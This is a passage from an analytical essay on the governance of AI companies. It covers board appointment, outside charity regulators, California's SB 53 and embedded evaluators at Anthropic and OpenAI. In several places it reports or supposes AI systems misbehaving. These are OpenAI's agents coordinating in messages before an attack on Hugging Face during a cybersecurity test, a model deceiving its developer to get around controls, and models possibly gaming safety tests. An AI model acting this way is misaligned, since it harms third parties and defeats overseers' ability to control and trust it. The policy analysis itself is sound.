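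By the 1990s the estate was worth billions of dollars and its trustees each received roughly $900,000 a year. Two of them had led chambers of the state legislature. In August 1997 five prominent residents published "Broken Trust", an essay that accused the trustees of mismanagement and the justices of making political appointments. Most of the justices soon said they would stop choosing trustees.

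The justices had appointed the trustees but had not supervised them well. The attorney general, Margery Bronster, investigated, and the IRS threatened to withdraw the estate's tax exemption unless the trustees left. In April 1999 the state senate refused to confirm Bronster for another term, and she lost her job. In May, 21 months after the essay, lower-court judges removed four of the five trustees, three of them temporarily, and the fifth offered to resign. All five had left permanently by the end of the year. A probate court, which supervises trusts, now appoints the trustees.

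The justices had no need to please the trustees, but they also had no particular reason to monitor them. They had a conflict of interest too, since a supreme court may have to hear appeals about the conduct of people it appointed. One bad experience doesn't rule out outside appointment, but it suggests that appointers need a duty to review what their appointees do.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much larger version for AI companies. The bill he introduced on 18 June 2026 would make companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales hand over half their stock to a public fund, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* and a bill summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Seven commissioners would vote the shares. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm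 them. No more than four could belong to one party, and seats would be reserved for experts in AI safety and fund management and for representatives of labour, privacy and public safety. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders also promises the government equal representation on each company's board.

The public may get less than half of the vote. American Action Forum's *An end to AI competition*, which criticises the bill, points out that companies would have to issue new shares to pay the tax. If a company with 100 shares issued 50 more, the fund would own 50 of 150, or a third. The company would have to issue 100 new shares for the fund to own half.

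Choosing OpenAI Group's directors requires Class N stock, so ordinary shares would not be enough. The bill's summary calls for shares "in exact proportion" to those outstanding. If that includes Class N stock, the commissioners would share the Foundation's power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. If it doesn't, they would need other shareholders' votes to reach the two-thirds required to remove a director. Even if they held half the votes, they would need a third of the rest. In either case, the Foundation's directors would still choose one another.

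The commissioners would answer indirectly to voters, unlike OpenAI's directors or Anthropic's trustees. But the fund would also pay out 5 per cent of its value each year, initially more than $1,000 per person in America. A commissioner who delayed a profitable model could reduce those payments, so public ownership would not remove the financial pressure to release it. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) explains that some people who share Sanders's concern about concentrated power want a different remedy.

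### Citizens drawn by lot and the golden share

Drawing citizens by lot avoids low turnout and political patronage. Organisers invite people at random and balance the group by traits such as age, sex and education so that it resembles the population. Nobody campaigns for a place, and an organised faction can't increase its share by signing up supporters.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) suggests two ways to involve citizens in governing an AI company. In the first, a purpose trust would hold a golden share, a single share that can outvote all the others. A committee of citizens, either drawn by lot or elected by the people the company affects, would run the trust. In the second, officials such as state governors would nominate candidates for an oversight board, and citizens drawn by lot would choose among them. Two or three board members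 might also have to vote as a public poll or citizens' assembly directed.

The second version is more practical for choosing directors. A hundred ordinary people would struggle to find candidates who understand both AI and corporate finance, but they could question shortlisted candidates. The governors would have considerable power, though, because citizens could elect only candidates the governors had shortlisted.

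Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the closest existing arrangement to the golden share, but its trustees choose their own successors, and its stock does not outvote the other shares on every question. If citizens drawn by lot replaced the trustees, trustees would no longer choose their successors, but investors could still use the override, and the citizens would still depend on the company for information.

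No AI company appears to have let citizens drawn by lot choose its directors. Companies have instead asked the public for advice. Seger and colleagues mention Meta's public deliberations on difficult policy questions and OpenAI's grants for experiments in setting rules for AI. These examples show that companies can organise public deliberation, but managers remained free to ignore the advice. Citizens with real power over a valuable company would face much more lobbying, and nobody knows how well they would resist it.

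Other proposals would use citizens to check companies without changing who chooses the directors. After Altman's dismissal, the political theorist Hélène Landemore and her co-author argued that citizens' assemblies should hold AI companies to account. Landemore's *We need to democratize AI* argues against leaving this to companies or governments. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI* proposes that a randomly selected council of citizens choose a few "constitutions", the documents that set out a model's values. Companies would have to adopt one to win federal contracts.

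### Changes that leave the choice with the board

There is a serious argument for letting boards choose their own members. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) suggests that a body that advises or checks an AI company is more independent if it appoints its own later members, because otherwise the company could gradually change the body's direction. Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, chooses new members through its own membership committee, and the public can suggest candidates. But Meta appoints the trustees who manage the organisation behind the board, so the board is not wholly separate from the company.

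The argument is strongest when the alternative is appointment by the company. It is weaker for the OpenAI Foundation, where most of the people choosing new directors also run or oversee the company.

**Separate boards** would address that problem directly. The nonprofits and labour leaders who petitioned California's attorney general wanted OpenAI's charitable assets to go to one or more nonprofits with a "genuinely independent" board (San Francisco Foundation, *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust*). A less drastic version would leave the assets where they are and bar the Foundation's directors from sitting on OpenAI Group's board. The Foundation's directors could then dismiss the company's directors without dismissing themselves, but they would need strong rights to information. Not For Private Gain has asked for less. It wanted directors who serve on both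 boards to report how they manage their divided loyalties, and to act if they find they cannot. It also argued that Altman should be ineligible to run the Foundation.

Michael Klausner and Jonathan Small proposed another division, this one within a single charity. Some directors would oversee managers, and the rest would help in other ways. Peppiatt, in *Searching for Optimal Governance on the Nonprofit Board*, rejects this because directors have limited time and oversight would take some of them away from other useful work. He would have boards build oversight into their regular meetings and make each director's part in it more visible. His objection matters most at charities that rely on directors for donations and free advice, and less at the OpenAI Foundation, which can have directors who do little except oversee.

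**Term limits** bring new people onto a self-perpetuating board, but the existing directors still choose them. Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms, renewable twice, for a maximum of nine years. On a nine-member board where one director reaches the limit each year, replacing a majority would take five years, and the remaining directors would have voted on every newcomer. If someone outside the board controls the limit, they can also use it against directors, as happened to the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's.

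Fan and Nguyen's main proposal is to amend state company law so that every AI start-up's board must have a **safety committee** of three independent directors who are experts in AI safety. The committee would commission regular audits and recommend safety rules to the full board. Fan and Nguyen compare it to the audit, pay and nominating committees of listed companies. But the federal regulation they cite for those committees mainly requires companies to disclose whether they have them, so it is a weaker precedent than they suggest.

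They also suggest that the National Venture Capital Association, a trade group for investors, could publish a list of possible members. This would make it easier for start-ups to find experts, but the investors' own association would be helping to select the people meant to restrain the companies they invest in. A committee that can only make recommendations is also weaker than the OpenAI Foundation's, which can halt a release. Axon, which makes Tasers, had an outside ethics board until 2022. Nine of its 11 members resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. The resignations drew attention to the dispute but left the company with fewer critics advising it.

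**Giving the board its own staff and lawyers** would help directors who depend on managers for information. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI's safety committee to have full-time staff and outside experts, and to record in writing its reasons for important decisions when it makes them. Lawyers who answered only to the board could advise a director on whether to oppose the chief executive. The board would still decide whom to hire and whether to follow their advice.

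All four changes leave the board electing its own successors. Separate boards come closest to an outside check, but only on the company's directors.

### A disputed release

Suppose a charity with nine directors appoints the board of an AI company, which plans to release a model in two weeks. Some of the company's safety researchers think it is dangerous. Seven of the charity's directors approve the release and two object. Under rules like OpenAI's original bylaws, the seven could remove the two that afternoon, and nobody outside could replace the seven without going to court. The reforms would change the position like this:

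| Reform | Whose directors could change | Who would decide | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding member elections | The charity's | Members | At the next election; perhaps weeks if they can call a special meeting |
| Advisory vote, as at Wikimedia | The charity's | The sitting board | About seven months in 2025, from May to December |
| Outside appointment | The charity's | Judges or officials | Days if they can also remove directors; 21 months at the Bishop Estate |
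| Golden share with a standing committee | The company's | Citizens | Days, if the committee is already in place |
| Citizens' assembly called for the dispute | Depends on its powers | Citizens | Ten weeks or more |
| Separate boards | The company's | The charity's board | One meeting, but seven of the nine approve |
| Term limits | The charity's | The sitting board | When the next term ends |
| Safety committee, staff and lawyers | Nobody's | Nobody | Never |

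The estimate for an assembly comes from *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024). The paper sketches a British assembly on AI, in which 100 citizens would deliberate for 60 hours over ten meetings. At one meeting a week, that would take ten weeks, plus the time needed to recruit the citizens.

Only a body that already exists and has the power to remove directors could act before the release. But that body could just as quickly dismiss directors who were holding back a dangerous model. To prevent this, Schuett and colleagues would require a special majority and a special reason, such as misconduct, and would rule out removal over "substantive decisions". That would protect cautious directors, but also the seven, since approving a release is a substantive decision.

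A safety committee with the power to halt releases could not replace any directors, but it might matter most in those two weeks. If it delayed the model's release for three months, the organisation's members would have time to call a special meeting, or an assembly could hear the evidence. But if the seven directors also chose the committee's members, they could replace those members before the committee voted.

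## Proposals to add outside enforcers

Other reforms would let directors keep electing their successors but give outsiders more power to inspect the board's work, remove directors for misconduct or take them to court. England and Denmark already have specialist regulators for this. American scholars have been proposing one since 1960. California has begun to regulate what AI companies do, regardless of who sits on their boards.

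### The Charity Commission for England and Wales

Parliament set up the Charity Commission in 1853, when suing a charity's trustees in the Court of Chancery was slow and expensive. The Commission now has about 170,000 charities on its register and more than 400 staff. Lott and colleagues counted about 355 people doing similar work across the United States. Ministers appoint the Commission's chair but cannot tell the Commission how to decide a case.

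Under the Charities Act 2011, the Charity Commission for England and Wales can open an inquiry without going to court. It can then demand documents, freeze bank accounts, suspend trustees and appoint an interim manager to run the charity. If it finds misconduct or mismanagement, or needs to protect the charity's property, it can remove trustees and appoint new ones. Since 2016 it has also been able to ban a person from running any charity for up to 15 years. Trustees can appeal to a tribunal.

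In June 2022 the Charity Commission opened an inquiry into the Captain Tom Foundation, named after an army veteran who raised nearly £39 million for health charities during the pandemic. Its report, published in November 2024, found repeated misconduct by his daughter and her husband, who had benefited personally from their links with the charity. The Commission banned them from being charity trustees, her for ten years and him for eight.

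The Commission can act faster in an emergency by suspending trustees during an inquiry. In the disputed release described earlier, a regulator with these powers could in principle suspend the seven directors within the two weeks, but it would need grounds. The Act bars the Commission from running a charity itself, and an honest decision is not misconduct merely because the Commission would have decided differently. Seven directors who had read the evidence and sincerely judged the model safe enough would probably keep their seats. The regulator would have a much stronger case if the seven had hidden test results from the other two directors.

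A specialist regulator can also neglect its work. In 2013 the National Audit Office, which checks public spending, concluded that the Commission was not regulating charities effectively. The Commission had registered the Cup Trust, a charity that took in £176 million through a tax-avoidance scheme and gave about £55,000 to good causes. The Commission opened 15 statutory inquiries in 2012–13 and 64 the following year, after heavy criticism in Parliament. The number of badly run charities can't have quadrupled in a year, so the low figure for 2012–13 probably reflected the Commission's reluctance to act.

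### Denmark's foundation authority

Denmark's system is a closer match for OpenAI, because the Danish Business Authority supervises foundations that control companies. Under a 2014 Act, the authority can order an investigation, cut directors' pay it considers excessive and remove directors who have proved unfit. The board also needs the authority's consent to change the foundation's charter or make an unusual transaction that could put the charter's purpose at risk.

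The authority checks whether a board has followed the law and its charter, but leaves business decisions to the board. The Novo Nordisk Foundation therefore did not have to persuade the authority that replacing Novo Nordisk's directors in 2025 was wise.

The consent rule is stronger than anything in OpenAI's restructuring agreements, which give the attorneys general 21 days' notice of certain changes but no veto. Under a Danish-style rule, OpenAI would have needed approval for its 2024 plan to end the nonprofit's control. An attorney general who objects to such a plan has to go to court and may lose, whereas a regulator whose consent is required can withhold it, leaving the charity to challenge the refusal.

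### American proposals for a charity regulator

Kenneth Karst, a law professor, argued in an influential 1960 *Harvard Law Review* article that attorneys general had too many other duties to supervise charities well, and that each US state should give the job to a specialist board. In 1975 the Filer Commission, a private group that studied philanthropy, recommended a permanent national commission on the nonprofit sector but would have left enforcement mainly with the IRS. Joel Fleishman of Duke University suggested a federal charities regulator in 1999.

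Marion Fremont-Smith, a former head of charity enforcement in Massachusetts, was more cautious. In her 2004 book on nonprofit law, she put more weight on improving the existing enforcers, for example by letting the IRS share more information with the states. Congress loosened the limits on sharing in 2006 but did not create a new regulator.

Cost is one obstacle to creating a new regulator. In 1969 Congress imposed a tax on private foundations' investment income, partly to pay for supervising them, but the money went into general government funds. A new regulator could lose its funding in the same way. It could instead charge charities a fee, but a flat fee would burden small charities most, and a fee based on assets would make the regulator depend on the largest ones.

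Critics also fear political control, and they have some evidence from England. In 2018 a parliamentary committee unanimously rejected the government's choice to chair the Charity Commission, Tina Stowell, a former Conservative leader of the House of Lords. The government appointed her anyway. An American president might use a federal regulator against charities he disliked. In May 2025, during a wider dispute between his administration and Harvard, Donald Trump said he would take away the university's tax exemption. Giving the regulator a single head protected from dismissal would not prevent this, because the Supreme Court held in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) that the president must be free to dismiss the sole head of such an agency.

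The Constitution also restricts regulators in other ways. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's rule that charities report their major donors to the attorney general, because the rule interfered too much with freedom of association. A federal regulator would also have to enforce directors' duties that come mostly from state law. A state regulator would avoid that problem, but a California regulator might have to settle how far the state can control the internal affairs of a Delaware corporation such as the OpenAI Foundation.

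### Letting more people sue

Since a regulator may fail to act, some reformers would also let more people sue. Hansmann, for example, wanted to include donors and customers. In 1993, Mary Grace Blasko and two co-authors examined the American cases on plaintiffs with a special interest. They found that courts considered how extreme the charity's conduct was, whether there were signs of bad faith, whether the attorney general was likely to act and how clearly the plaintiff belonged to a group the charity served. A legislature could turn these factors into a test, but the last would still be hard to apply to a charity meant to benefit all of humanity.

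English law has a broader rule, which lets a person "interested" in a charity sue over how its trustees run it, usually with the Charity Commission's permission. If the Commission refuses, the person can ask a High Court judge for permission instead. A similar right to ask a judge would have helped Musk when California's attorney general did not answer his request to sue as a relator.

Employees often know more than donors or regulators. OpenAI's staff saw the messages between its AI agents two months before the attack on Hugging Face. The law could use such knowledge as the federal False Claims Act does in cases of fraud against the government. Under that Act, an employee can file a case in secret, which gives the Justice Department time to investigate and decide whether to take it over. If the case succeeds, the employee usually receives between 15 and 30 per cent of the money recovered.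 A version for charities could make the directors responsible pay the reward, so that it did not come out of charitable funds.

But employees who could sue would not always do so to protect the mission. If OpenAI's staff had been able to sue their board in November 2023, almost all of them would have had a reason to, and the directors might have spent the five days between firing Sam Altman and agreeing to his return preparing for court. Any new right to sue should therefore cover only specific breaches of duty, and a judge should reject weak cases early. Other common safeguards require plaintiffs to ask the board to act before suing, or to pay the charity's costs if they sue in bad faith.

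Lawsuits by competitors need an additional rule, because a rival such as Musk could gain from a settlement that weakened the charity. Requiring the attorney general or the judge to approve any settlement would reduce that risk without excluding a plaintiff with good evidence.

### Publishing more of what boards do

Disclosure would help all these enforcers and cost much less than a new regulator. Many English hospitals belong to NHS foundation trusts, which must normally hold their board meetings in public and keep a public register of directors' interests. GiveWell, an American charity that evaluates other charities, has posted recordings and papers from its board meetings.

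OpenAI, by contrast, has become less open to outside scrutiny. For years it stated in its tax filings that it would provide its governing documents, financial statements and conflict-of-interest policy on request. *Wired* reported in January 2024 that OpenAI had declined to provide most of them when the magazine asked.

A public register would make it easier to judge the interests of directors such as Altman and D'Angelo. It should record the size of each stake and whether the director took part in decisions that affected it. Publishing minutes is harder, because a discussion of a model's weaknesses could help attackers. Directors who expect strangers to read the minutes may also settle disagreements in private calls. One compromise would be to publish the votes promptly and the reasons later, with sensitive technical details removed.

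Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to use its first yearly report on the mission to publish the board resolution that defines the Safety and Security Committee's authority, explain which decisions count as "safety and security", and say whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. It also asks whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers. These requests are practical because OpenAI already has the information, but the restructuring agreements do not require OpenAI to disclose it.

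The SEC could make some of these disclosures compulsory by granting the July 2026 request from the coalition Eyes On OpenAI for fuller disclosure before the share offering. Aguilar and Bracy, two of the coalition's members, point out that the company's articles do not define safety and security either. Investors valuing the shares therefore need the same definition as campaigners checking whether the board is doing its job.

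However, the SEC's job is to protect investors. It can require OpenAI to disclose that the Foundation may put the mission before the share price, but it has no reason to object if the Foundation never puts the mission first. Better disclosure might even encourage investors to demand that the Foundation have less control.

### What California's SB 53 requires

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, regulates the development of AI directly. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, including those from models it uses only internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through means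 such as a biological weapon or an AI system escaping its developer's control.

Developers must report certain serious incidents to California's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They may not punish safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and pass the reports to their directors at least every quarter. OpenAI's first board complained that it could not rely on the chief executive for information. This requirement would have helped with that problem, but it does not force directors to act on what they learn.

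The incident rules have a gap. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and the attack on Hugging Face caused neither. A model that deceives its developer to get around its controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test at the time, so lawyers could argue about whether the exception for such tests applied.

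Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, up to $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for a company worth about $850 billion. The law also depends on a framework that the company writes for itself. In May 2026 OpenAI published a new framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules, and Not For Private Gain considers it weaker than the company's older Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to stop development when a model reaches certain critical abilities and to have outsiders test its models. The new framework drops the commitment to stop development and says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input.

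### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reason for such access. Outsiders had usually tested a model only shortly before its release, but the problems behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development.

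Anthropic was first, giving access in October to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators have desks, company equipment and use of internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

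OpenAI followed in November with four organisations and narrower terms, which it announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These are the main arrangements at the two companies:

| Evaluator | What its staff can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Much of what an employee can see | Its risk assessments, after any redactions Anthropic requires |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information |
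| METR, at OpenAI | Records and versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, subject to redaction and possible delay |
| Transluce, at OpenAI for six weeks | A few models, selected internal tests and safety documents | Findings on released models only; OpenAI can ask for redactions |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

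In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research stresses its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes one limit, which is that Apollo cannot publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* confirms that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

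The Transluce agreement could still make a real difference to OpenAI's nonprofit board, because it will give OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee a source of information that managers don't control. The committee will receive the unredacted report, and Transluce can take a concern straight to the committee if talking to managers is not enough. This is a modest start, since the pilot lasts six weeks and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends, although it does not pay Transluce for the work.

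METR's first reports under the new access show how much a company can keep from the public. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, but readers have to trust METR's judgement because they cannot check it.

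METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold, a point the company had an interest in contesting.

That review weakens the case Gyges (2026) made two months earlier in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, which answers its title's question with a flat no. Gyges is right that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it, and METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Amodei's comparison is too generous, because a bank supervisor has legal authority. Still, removing METR after an unwelcome report would now embarrass Anthropic, so the arrangement puts some pressure on the company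 while it lasts.

### Whether public rules make the board less important

Laws have an advantage over reforming one company's board because they also bind its competitors. Fried and Reiter doubt the value of having careful directors at only one or two AI companies, and a law that applied to every developer would address that doubt. We worry less about who elects a drug company's directors because a regulator decides whether its drugs are safe enough to sell.

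Unlike drug regulation, SB 53 doesn't require an official to approve a model before its release, and it lets each company choose most of the standards in its framework. A board that doesn't care about safety can accept the minimum instead of insisting on a demanding framework, so the quality of the board affects the rules that the state enforces.

Stricter rules would depend less on the board, but nobody yet knows exactly what they should require. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that models may have learned to do well on the existing tests. A law that required companies to pass those tests could give false reassurance for years. Without settled methods, evaluators can't reliably certify a model as safe either, which is a good reason for them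 to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other researchers can find mistakes.

People inside a company can notice new dangers before legislators identify them. But OpenAI's staff saw warning signs before the Hugging Face attack and still advised that there was no need to stop the test. An embedded evaluator might have recognised the danger sooner or missed it too. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if companies give its findings little weight in their decisions.

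Evaluators cannot remove a director, but they can help people who have that power. A confidentiality agreement usually does not defeat a subpoena, so an attorney general could probably obtain evidence that a company had redacted from a public report. An attorney general with authority over the OpenAI Foundation could use such evidence to ask a court to remove directors who had breached their duties. Similar evidence about Anthropic would be harder to use against its trustees, because no attorney general has clear authority over them.
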